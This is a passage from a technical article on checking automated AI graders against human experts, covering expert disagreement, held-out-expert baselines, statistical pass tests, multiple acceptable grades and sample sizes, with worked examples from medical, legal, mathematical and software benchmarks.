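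Single graders in law do not seem to have become much more reliable since 1968. Nagl reports an ICC of 0.63 for one reviewer in BenGER, a 2026 benchmark of German legal case solutions in which three reviewers graded independently. By the formula, the average of the three would have a reliability of 0.84. In another German study, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 practice exams on the usual scale of 0 to 18 points, with a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points.

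That gap overstates the typical disagreement, because it compares the two most extreme of about 15 graders. If the grades roughly follow a bell curve, two graders picked at random would differ by about 2 points, which is still enough to decide whether a borderline student passes.

### What physicians disagree about

The most detailed account of expert disagreement over AI answers comes from medicine. For HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, physicians checked a large set of AI replies against written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. In each judgement, a physician decided whether a reply met one of 34 criteria. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion.

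The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, the kappa between two physicians would be about 0.37, almost the same as for the invented pharmacists. This is a rough figure that pools all the criteria.

Borgohain and Mariathas then fitted a statistical model to find where the variation in the grades comes from. The model estimates each physician's general leniency and each criterion's general difficulty, and leaves the remaining variation unexplained.

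| Source | Share of variance in grades |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Left at the level of the case | 81.8% |

They interpret these shares using terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about unwanted variation in professional judgement. Level noise is a difference in overall severity, as when one physician passes 85% of replies and another passes 70% of similar ones. Pattern noise depends on the combination of person and case. For example, a physician might be lenient in general but strict about doses for children, while a colleague is the reverse. Occasion noise occurs when the same person would grade the same case differently on another day.

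The 2.4% is a small amount of level noise. Seven physicians had unusually lopsided records, but removing their votes lowered the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points. Screening out harsh and lenient physicians would therefore help a builder very little. Physicians did differ in how they read particular criteria. When the researchers accounted for each physician being strict on one criterion and lenient on another, these differences explained about half of the share previously attributed to the criteria.

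Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise combined, which overstates the noise. Their model has no separate term for the case, so this share also includes real differences between replies, such as whether a reply told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A rough calculation can separate the two. Two physicians grading the same case differ about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no grades, the variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11, while the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement about the same case therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the variance, and differences between replies that the physicians agree on account for a little over 20%.

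Disagreement between physicians is also very hard to predict. The criterion explains between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagree, and no two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in their dispute rates. A predictor based on features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion reached an AUC of 0.58, meaning it had a 58% chance of ranking a disputed case above an undisputed one, compared with 50% for guessing. Numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing. Someone building a grader who wants to know which cases are contentious will probably need two experts to grade them.

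Physicians mostly agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on the ones in between. Some of this pattern is automatic, because the measure of quality comes from the same grades. After a correction for that, the quality of the reply explains about 3% of the variation in how much physicians agree.

The most useful result concerns the 8,526 cases that a separate group of physicians had already classified by what was uncertain about the patient's question. In some, the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, which more information could fix, while in others the medicine itself was uncertain.

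| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement between physicians by 2.55, while true medical uncertainty made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.01). Physicians can agree that the evidence on a treatment is mixed and that a good reply should say so. But if a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child without stating the child's age or weight, one physician may want the chatbot to ask for them, while another accepts a reply that lists doses by weight.

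### Reducing disagreement

The HealthBench result suggests giving graders fuller cases. If filling the gaps lowered the disputed share of incomplete cases from 28.0% to the 13.2% found for clear questions, the disputed share of all 8,526 cases would fall from 19% to 13%. This estimate is optimistic, because Borgohain and Mariathas observed an association and did not rewrite any cases. The criteria may explain part of the difference, since those about seeking context were the most disputed group in the dataset, at 30%.

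Adding a patient's age and medicines to a case takes only a few minutes, but it can make the test less realistic because real patients leave things out. A benchmark that supplies every detail also can't measure whether a chatbot asks for missing ones. One compromise is to leave the patient's message unchanged and tell the graders what to expect of a reply when a detail is missing.

A rubric written for the task can help more where graders have had little guidance. Nagl cites a German mock exam in public law where one group's grades were spread over 5.25 points and those of a group with a point scheme over 2.94. In a study of Thai bar exam essays, three examiners had an alpha of 0.36 overall but 0.75 where the grading rules were explicit. Rubrics take a lot of expert time, though. Each task and its rubric in PLawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark, took about three hours of expert time. At the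 rates for American lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, that would cost $375 for a lawyer from a data-labelling company and $3,000 for one from a large firm.

Written criteria also leave plenty of room for disagreement, as HealthBench shows. A British study found that shared criteria did not make law marking consistent unless the markers also met to compare their grading. Some gains in agreement are only apparent. For example, replacing a ten-point scale with pass or fail may raise percent agreement simply because it hides the difference between a 6 and a 9.

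Training graders together addresses some of this. In the management study, Ozturk Birim and colleagues had their three experts discuss two sample tasks before they answered questions about the rest independently. Organisers of high-stakes exams have graders practise on the same scripts, then mix in scripts with known scores to catch anyone whose severity drifts. A two-hour session for five experts costs $470 at GDPval wages and $5,000 at the top rate for oncologists. If the panel resembles the HealthBench physicians, the session should concentrate on what the criteria mean, because the experts will already differ little in overall severity.

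Adjudication settles disputes after they arise. The method that takes the least expert time is to call in a third expert only when two disagree. For pass-or-fail grades, this produces the same majority as three grades for every case, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. At HealthBench's dispute rate, it takes about 2.2 grades per case instead of 3. The alternative is to hold meetings, as Ozturk Birim and colleagues did with their experts over four disputed tasks out of 15. Meetings take longer, and Geijer and colleagues warn that the more experienced rater may sway the less experienced one.

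Adjudication produces a single grade per case, but it doesn't show that the experts agree. The *SummEval* experts agreed much more closely in their second round, and Nagl notes that graders tend to move towards a grade they have already seen. Reports should give the level of agreement before discussion.

### Error or information

Some disagreement will remain after all this. Researchers have traditionally treated it as error, assuming that every paper has a correct grade and each reader misses it by some amount. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), many readers graded the same student papers, and more than half of the variability in their grades came from random variation or readers' idiosyncratic preferences. If this variability is error, the remedy is to average over more readers, and the builder can use the Spearman–Brown formula to calculate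 how many are needed.

The other view is that disagreement can be a property of the case, and that averaging the grades hides it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research on data labelling that makes this argument. Aroyo and Welty, for instance, argued in 2015 that labels differ because content is ambiguous and instructions are incomplete, as well as because people differ. A pooled label turns a 3–2 split and a unanimous vote into the same grade. If a model grader gives the minority's grade in a 3–2 split, it is marked wrong, even though a sizeable share of experts agrees with it.

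Law is a strong example because German examination law explicitly allows more than one right answer. An examiner must not mark a defensible solution as wrong if the student argues for it consistently. Two professors may disagree about which solution is better without either being wrong, and an average of their grades would describe neither position.

Which view fits depends on the source of the disagreement, and the HealthBench data cannot settle this because 94.1% of the cases have only two graders. Suppose that in every case 87% of physicians would give one grade and 13% the other. Two random physicians would then disagree 22.5% of the time, and a larger panel could find a clear majority in every case. But the disagreement rate would also be 22.5% if physicians were unanimous on 55% of cases and evenly divided on the other 45%. More graders would then only give a more precise estimate of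 the even split in the divided cases.

Five graders per case would help distinguish the two. Splits of 3–2 would occur in about 13% of cases in the first world and 28% in the second. A few hundred cases would be enough to see the difference, and the builder could go back to one or two graders for the rest.

Another test is to have experts grade some of the same cases again after a few weeks, once they have forgotten their first grades. If they contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, most of the disagreement is occasion noise, and averaging their grades is right. If each expert grades consistently, they disagree because they hold different standards. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, and Borgohain and Mariathas consider this the most important gap to fill.

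A study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies on two occasions suggests that occasion noise can be large. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. In an earlier study of how far pathologists agreed on such biopsies, the figure for atypia was 48%. The studies measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but these pathologists were apparently not much more consistent with themselves than with others.

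For most panels, it makes sense to average the grades by default and make exceptions for cases where the experts still disagree after a second look. For those cases, the builder can record every grade that a competent expert defended and accept any of them from the model grader. This takes more expert time, but forcing a single grade can lead to a worse choice of model grader. Nagl cites a 2025 study of tasks with several defensible grades, in which choosing model graders by how well they matched forced single labels led to graders that performed up to 31% worse.

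## Comparing the grader with the experts

Developers often claim that a model grader is about as good as a human expert. To test this, they need to know how often the grader agrees with the experts and how often the experts agree with each other. The comparison is fair only if they calculate both figures the same way and on the same answers.

### The GDPval grader

In GDPval, graders choose between a model's deliverable and one by a human professional. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as:

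agreement = average of (1 − |H − G|)

H is an expert's score and G is the model grader's score for the same deliverable. Agreement is 1 if the two scores give the same verdict, 0 if they give opposite verdicts, and one half if one is a tie and the other is a preference. Agreement between experts uses the same formula with two experts' scores.

The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. These figures are fairly comparable because both measure agreement between two individuals. The gap of five points is larger than it looks, because coin tosses would score about 50% if experts preferred each side equally often. The grader is 15.7 points above that level, about three quarters of the experts' 20.8 points.

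As in MT-Bench, agreement also depends on how much the competing answers differ in quality. If experts preferred the professional's work to a weak model's 90% of the time, a grader could reach 90% agreement by always choosing the professional's work, without examining either answer. Patwardhan and colleagues found that both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest models. A grader's agreement with experts will therefore probably fall as the models it grades improve.

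The 65.7% agreement figure excludes the 12 tasks that the automated grader can't grade. Assuming 50% agreement on those tasks would lower the figure only to 64.8%, but anyone who needs grades for all 220 tasks still needs people to grade those 12. The grader also displays some fonts incorrectly and has trouble with sounds other than speech.

A more serious problem is that the grader agreed less well with experts on the work of OpenAI's strongest models. The grader is a version of GPT-5, and models often favour their own output. GDPval is meant to compare models from different developers, so errors that depend on the developer are worse than errors spread evenly over all models, which mostly cancel out in a ranking.

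### How a pooled label flatters a grader

Many studies pool the experts' grades into one label for each answer, then compare the grader's agreement with that label to the agreement between two individual experts. This favors the grader, because the pooled label is easier to match than another expert's grade.

Suppose every expert is right about 80% of pass-or-fail answers, the grader is too, and they all make their mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), which is 68% of the time. The majority of three experts is right 89.6% of the time, so the grader agrees with it 73.8% of the time (0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104). The grader therefore appears almost six points better than an expert, although it is equally accurate. This apparent advantage grows with the size of the panel, as the grader's agreement with the majority rises to 76.5% for five experts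 and approaches 80% for very large panels. With three experts, even a grader that is right only 73% of the time would agree with the majority about 68% of the time, and so appear as good as an expert.

The remedy is a held-out-expert baseline. The builder sets one expert's grades aside, pools the others' grades, and measures how well the held-out expert agrees with the pool. The builder repeats this for each expert and combines the results. With four experts in the example above, each held-out expert agrees with the majority of the other three 73.8% of the time, the same rate as the grader. The baseline needs no new grades, but it helps little with a panel of three, because the two remaining experts have no majority when they disagree.

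*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applies this baseline to three software benchmarks. One covers commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. Its creators had found that GPT-4 correlated with the average of six raters about as well as pairs of raters correlated with each other, and had concluded that GPT-4 performed comparably. The other two cover code summaries and code readability. The paper takes the best grader from each original study and measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. The table shows five of the paper's nine comparisons.

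| Quality rated | Raters with each other | Held-out rater with pooled label | Grader with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of Java code summaries | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Content of Python code summaries | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commit message describes what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit message explains why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The grader fell below the held-out rater in all nine comparisons, although the gap for explaining why was small and the gap for readability could be due to chance. It seems to beat the raters in the last two rows, but the held-out rater is the right baseline. Not all the raters were experienced professionals. Volunteers rated the commit messages and computer science students rated readability, so a panel of senior engineers might set a higher standard.

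He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several AI agents. Each of the five came closer to the pooled label than the original grader in at most four of the nine comparisons. The tests reused the original studies' prompts word for word, so newer models might do better with prompts written for them. Readability was an exception, where CodeVisionary, one of the multi-agent systems, reached 0.52 and the held-out rater only 0.40.

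### Clear and contested answers

Overall agreement can also hide where a grader goes wrong. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, recommend sorting items by how far people agreed on them and comparing the grader with people in each group. In one of their datasets, five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet made the same decisions, with these results in Krippendorff's alpha:

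| People who gave the same label | Share of items | People with each other | Grader with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Five of five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The grader does much worse than a person on the items where everyone agreed. It looks slightly better than a person overall only because of the disputed items. Elangovan and colleagues show that even random labels can appear to do reasonably well on such items. When two people disagree on an item, their agreement with each other is zero, so a third label cannot agree with them less than that.

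Sorting items by the panel's own grades also distorts the comparison. If three experts give an answer 1, 3 and 5 points, their distances from the median of the other two grades are 3, 0 and 3 points, an average of 2. Someone who picks a whole number from 1 to 5 at random would be only 1.2 points, on average, from the panel's median of 3. Random guessing beats the experts here only because the answer was chosen for their disagreement. On unanimous answers, the distortion favors the experts, because their agreement is perfect by definition and even another expert would probably not match it.

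He and colleagues controlled for this by having different raters choose the contested items and set the baseline. Half of the commit messages were contested on how well they explained the reason for a change. On these, GPT-4 had an apparent lead of 0.23, with an alpha of 0.63 with the pooled label compared with 0.40 between raters. The lead fell to 0.06 against a held-out rater, and to 0.03 when three raters picked the contested messages and the other three set the baseline.

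The code summaries had too few raters for this, so He and colleagues put a human rater in the grader's place. On the most contested summaries, GPT-4-turbo had led the held-out raters by 0.43 in both Java and Python. The human also appeared to lead, by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. When GPT-4-turbo was scored against the same people as the human, it led by only 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python. Its apparent lead on contested summaries is therefore no evidence that it judges them better than a person does.

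The shortfall on clear items is more robust. On commit messages that five raters had rated unanimously, the sixth rater's agreement with them was 0.93 on what had changed and 0.76 on why. GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower on both. Elangovan and colleagues did not run this check, so some of the gap between 0.83 and 1.00 in their data is probably an artefact of how the items were selected.

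A builder choosing between many graders may still want a single score. He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which is 0 for random scoring and 1 for a grader as close to individual raters as they are to each other:

HCA = Σ w (R − G) / Σ w (R − E)

For each answer, G is the grader's average distance from the raters, E is the raters' average distance from each other, and R is the distance expected from a random scorer that uses only the frequency of each score. The weight w is R − E, or zero if that is negative, so answers on which the raters agree count most.

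In the worked example, raters score three answers (5, 5, 5), (4, 4, 3) and (1, 3, 5), and the grader gives the first two a 4. The first answer has a weight of 2, the second has a weight of 0.67, and the third is excluded. HCA is 0.60, so the grader is 60% of the way from random scoring to human agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.75 and 0.87 on the two commit-message criteria, while GPT-4-turbo ranged from 0.29 to 0.66 on the code summaries.

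### A test that gives a verdict

A baseline shows how far a grader is from the experts, but someone still has to decide whether that is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this decision into a statistical test. At least three experts and the grader grade the same 50 to 100 answers. The builder then follows these steps:

1. Set one expert aside.
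2. For each answer, find the share of the remaining experts who gave the same grade as the model grader, and the share who gave the same grade as the held-out expert. Whichever share is larger wins the answer. For numerical scores, the smaller distance from the remaining experts wins.
3. Calculate how often the grader wins or ties, and how often the held-out expert does.
4. Test whether the grader's rate is significantly higher than the expert's rate minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the grader is.
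5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Pass the grader if it beats at least half of the experts in this sense.

Step 4 uses a paired t-test:

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d is the expert's rate minus the grader's, s is the standard deviation of the differences on individual answers, and n is the number of answers. Suppose that out of 100 answers the expert wins 18, the grader wins 12 and they tie on 70. The expert's rate is 0.88 and the grader's is 0.82, so d is 0.06, and s is about 0.55. With an allowance of 0.2, t is −2.6 and the grader beats this expert (p ≈ 0.006), but with an allowance of 0.1, t is −0.7 and it does not (p ≈ 0.23).

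Whether a grader passes therefore depends heavily on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They tested four graders with different allowances. Nearly all passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. They accept any value that the researcher can justify, for instance by how serious mistakes would be.

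An allowance of 0.2 can be very generous. Suppose, as before, that three experts are each right about 80% of pass-or-fail answers. The grader or the held-out expert can win on an answer only when the other two experts agree, and the held-out expert's lead is 0.6 times the difference in accuracy. An allowance of 0.2 therefore equals 33 percentage points of accuracy. A coin toss would trail the expert by only 0.18, so with enough answers it would pass. Calderon and colleagues recommend a smaller allowance when experts agree poorly, and at 0.1 the grader would have to be right at least 63% of the time. A builder should set the allowance before seeing any results, and use a calculation like this one to find out how bad a grader could still pass.

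Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. With a plain prompt, none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. Results also varied between criteria within a dataset, so a builder should test each criterion separately. On images of skin lesions, for example, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

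A poor grader can pass when the experts give most items the same grade. In *SummEval*, the experts gave 89% of summaries full marks for consistency. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave most summaries full marks and was the only plain-prompted model to pass on that criterion, although its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rare grades in such cases.

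The test requires the same experts to grade all the answers, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human grades per answer, replaces one with the model's grade and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The grader passes if, allowing for statistical uncertainty, alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the humans' disagreement. If the humans' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall to 0.56. In simulations where the right answers were known, it made more correct decisions than the older test. It still needs three human grades per answer, so it can't be used on most of the HealthBench data, where nearly all cases have only two.

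Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on up to 20 datasets each, 201 model-dataset pairs in all. The models passed in 71 pairs (35%) with a standard prompt and in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompt. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because trying up to five prompts gives a model several chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

Omar and colleagues could check the test's verdicts on one dataset, a set of images with known labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But the permitted loss grows with human disagreement, so a random grader can pass when the humans' alpha is below 0.1. They advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

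### When more than one grade is right

All these comparisons use one grade per answer from each expert. But an expert may think either of two grades is reasonable, because the criterion has more than one sensible reading or the case lacks context. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from disagreement between experts, since all of them might accept the same two grades.

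Making experts choose one grade when they would accept either can make the better grader look worse. Suppose pharmacists grade 100 answers to medication questions. On 60 of them, every pharmacist accepts only one grade, and on the other 40 they would accept either a pass or a fail. When they have to choose, they pass all 40. Grader A gets all 60 clear answers right but fails the other 40, so it agrees with the pharmacists 60% of the time. Grader B gets 15 of the clear answers wrong but passes the other 40, so it agrees 85% of the time. A builder would pick grader B, even though the pharmacists would accept every grade that grader A gave.

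More forced choices would not reveal the mistake, because different sets of opinions can produce the same split. If 70% of pharmacists pass an answer, the other 30% may be certain that it should fail. Alternatively, 40% may be certain that it should pass, while the other 60% would accept either grade and split evenly. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the acceptable grades from forced choices unless the form has an option for every combination of grades, such as "either".

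Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking both experts and graders to mark every grade they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. Their study covered 11 rating tasks and nine models, and is the source of the loss of up to 31% that Nagl cites. In one experiment on whether online comments were toxic, Mistral Small ranked first of eight graders when measured against people's response sets, but second to last under forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice, although its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's.

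Response sets also let whoever uses the grades make the final decision. A hospital might fail an answer that could reasonably pass or fail, while a developer looking for clear mistakes might pass it. Experts do little extra work, since they only tick a second box when they would accept another grade.

### How many expert grades

Small samples can make any of these comparisons meaningless. For a random sample of n answers and an observed agreement of p, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

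margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a grader agrees with the pooled label on 80% of 30 answers, the margin of error is 14 percentage points. The grader's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%, a range that covers both poor and excellent graders.

Comparing the grader with a held-out expert takes even more data. Only answers where exactly one of them matches the pooled label affect the difference in their accuracy. If both are right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, this happens on 32% of answers. The margin of error for the difference is then about 1.96 × √(0.32 / n).

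| Answers graded | Margin for 80% agreement | Margin for the gap to one held-out expert |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±14 points | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±11 points |
| 200 | ±6 points | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±4 points | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±2 points | ±4 points |

Detecting a five-point gap, like the one in GDPval, would take roughly 490 answers. Averaging over several held-out experts lowers this number somewhat. If four clinicians each spent ten minutes per answer at GDPval wages, the 490 answers would cost about $15,000.

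This seems to conflict with the 50 to 100 answers that Calderon and colleagues recommend. Their test needs fewer because, with an allowance of 0.2, it checks only whether the grader is far worse than an expert. With that allowance, the best grader began to pass before 100 answers on most of their datasets, and before 50 on half of them. With an allowance of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150 answers, and on three datasets no number was enough. A hundred answers are therefore enough to rule out a bad grader, but not to show that a grader equals an expert to within a few points.

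The table also assumes that errors on different answers are unrelated. If 100 answers all respond to the same ten questions, the errors are probably related, and the true margin will be wider.

### Which answers to send to the experts

The simplest way to choose answers for the comparison is to pick them at random. The results then apply to the whole collection, and the margins above are valid. But random samples contain few examples of rare grades. If a grader gives 10% of answers a failing grade, a random sample of 100 will include only about ten fails. If experts confirm 80% of those, the margin of error on that figure is plus or minus 25 percentage points.

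A stratified sample can take 50 answers that the grader passed and 50 that it failed, which reduces the margin of error for the fails to 11 points. To estimate overall agreement, the builder has to weight the two groups by their real shares. If experts agree with 95% of passes and 80% of fails, overall agreement is 93.5% (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80), not the 87.5% in the sample.

Unell and colleagues use other models to choose the sample. Their method, Metric Match, has several models grade the whole collection, which costs little, and measures how closely the grader agrees with them. It then draws 20 random subsets and selects the one where this agreement is closest to that of the whole collection. Experts grade only that subset. The reasoning is that if the grader's agreement with the other models is typical in a sample, its agreement with the experts probably will be too.

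Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, Metric Match had an average error 18.7% lower than random selection, and needed 32.5% fewer expert grades for the same accuracy. On a medical dataset it saved up to $1,042, the cost of 25 expert grades. Its advantage was smaller in deciding whether a grader cleared a set threshold, where it did better than random selection in 65% of comparisons.

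Metric Match depends on models disagreeing with each other on roughly the same answers where the grader disagrees with experts. If all the models miss the same kind of dangerous advice, the builder cannot tell from their grades that the sample should contain more of it. Unell and colleagues also try to minimize the average error rather than make the estimate unbiased, so the usual margins of error do not apply. Metric Match is therefore most useful for quick checks while a grader is being developed. A builder who wants to publish a margin of error for the final comparison should use a random or properly weighted sample of answers that were not used to develop the grader.

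## Where graders and experts differ

An agreement rate shows how often a grader and the experts give different grades, but it doesn't show what kinds of mistakes the grader makes, which the builder also needs to know.

### Picking the winner and ranking the rest

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, recruited 149 practising American physicians to compare answers from four AI systems: OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for clinicians, and the general-purpose GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 620 questions came from physicians using OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026, and the graders received questions from their own specialty. In each of 1,156 comparisons, a physician read two unlabelled answers and marked which was better on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

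Feng and colleagues report each system's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, the difference was +24.7 for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence came first and GPT-5.5 last on all five qualities.

The three general-purpose models then graded the same pairs of answers. They mostly agreed with the physicians on the best system but ranked the others differently. Feng and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau:

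τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of systems that the grader and the physicians put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Four systems make six pairs, so there are 30 pairs across the five qualities. If there were no ties, the reported averages correspond to these counts:

| Grader | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
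| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |
| Jury of models | −0.067 | 14 |

A grader that always put OpenEvidence first and ordered the other three at random would match 22.5 pairs on average, and even Gemini did no better. GPT-5.5 matched 12 pairs. It would have matched at least 15 by always putting OpenEvidence first, so it must have ranked another system above OpenEvidence on at least one quality. The jury, which combined several models' verdicts, matched fewer pairs than the three models did on average.

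The physicians' own ranking is not exact. Claude and Gemini were almost level on accuracy, so their order could easily be due to chance. But this affects only one pair per quality, too few to explain all 18 pairs that GPT-5.5 got wrong. Individual physicians also agreed only loosely, with a weighted kappa between 0.23 and 0.38 on four qualities and 0.09 on verifiability, but averaging over hundreds of comparisons removes much of this noise from the ranking.

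The graders also reported larger differences between systems than the physicians did. This may be partly because the prompt told the graders to reserve ties for truly indistinguishable answers, while physicians comparing Claude with Gemini called the answers equally accurate about 45% of the time. The graders also used minimal reasoning, so the study may understate what they can do.

OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the authors is affiliated with it and the statistician did not know which system was which. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the survey. Registered users of OpenEvidence rated its accuracy at +33.8, while other physicians rated it at +22.6. These are reasons to be cautious about OpenEvidence's lead, especially since another 2026 study, with 12 physicians at one institution, found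 general-purpose tools better. They matter less for the comparison between graders and physicians. The physicians also chose GPT-5.5 as more accurate than Claude or Gemini only about 16% of the time.

### Too lenient or too strict

An automated grader can find a mistake and still give the wrong mark. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 students' answers to 14 high-school exam problems, using a reference solution and a points scheme. In one answer, a student simplifying a trigonometric function wrote 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro called this a "major error" but gave 11 points out of 14, because much of the later work followed correctly from the wrong function. The expert gave 2 points, judging that the error invalidated the later proof. In another answer, Gemini noticed that the student had checked only the first few terms of a sequence instead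 of proving the general pattern. It deducted one point for this and gave the answer 10 points overall, while the expert gave it 5.

A second expert marked 50 of the answers without seeing the first expert's marks. The two experts gave the same mark on 41 answers and differed by one point on the other nine. The models' marks matched expert marks much less closely. The match was better on a parallel set of 224 answers, which AI models wrote in imitation of students and experts marked in the same way.

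| Grader | Exact mark, students | Exact mark, AI answers | Off by two or more, students | Off by two or more, AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 82% | – | 0% | – |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 38% | 58% | 26% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 68% | 29% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 52% | 41% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 37% | 49% | 43% |

These figures do not show how many errors favoured the student. Mao and colleagues reviewed the 64 answers where Gemini was off by two or more points. In 26, Gemini and the experts disagreed about how heavily to penalise a mistake, and Gemini often gave credit that the points scheme did not allow. In another 20, the experts penalised gaps in the logic more heavily than Gemini did. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation.

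Mao and colleagues suspect that students' reasoning is harder to mark because it is less predictable. They used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to estimate how likely each step in a faulty passage was, given the steps before it. On their measure, which runs from 0 to 1, students' steps scored 0.11 and AI-written steps 0.33. Untidy writing does not seem to be the main problem, because when they rewrote 72 badly marked answers in a standard format, 89% of the marks were still off by at least two points. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

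The result matters for any grader that compares AI work with human work, as in GDPval. Testing a grader only on AI-written answers could overstate how well it judges the human work.

An automated grader can be stricter than a human expert. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 43 essay questions from mock papers for Level III of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, the last stage of a qualification for investment professionals. One certified human grader and GPT-4.1 each marked all 989 answers. They gave the same mark about 70% of the time, but the human's marks averaged 5.6 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100.

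The researchers suggest two reasons why GPT-4.1 graded more harshly than the human grader. The prompt told GPT-4.1 to be strict and follow the grading details exactly, and the reference answers were generally shorter than the models' answers. They did not test either explanation. With only one human grader, it is also impossible to tell whether GPT-4.1 was harsher than certified graders in general or just this one.

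The gap between the human's marks and GPT-4.1's varied by model, from 14.1 points higher from the human to 3.3 points higher from GPT-4.1. A gap of 5.6 points for every model would have left the ranking unchanged, but the human ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and GPT-4.1 ranked o4-mini first. The study used a pass mark of 65 for the whole exam. If that mark were applied to the essays alone, 15 models would pass on the human's marks and 10 on GPT-4.1's.

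### Different fields of mathematics

Severity can also vary between branches of one subject. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected proofs from five models for 272 problems at late undergraduate or early graduate level. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral coursework, spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Seven models marked the same proofs.

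In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging objects, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. Gonzalez and colleagues think the models rewarded combinatorial proofs for looking rigorous. In complex analysis, which applies calculus to complex numbers, DeepSeek-V3's marks were 0.14 too low on average and Grok 4's were 0.15 too low. Experts in this field often let a proof omit a standard step, while the models deducted marks for the omission.

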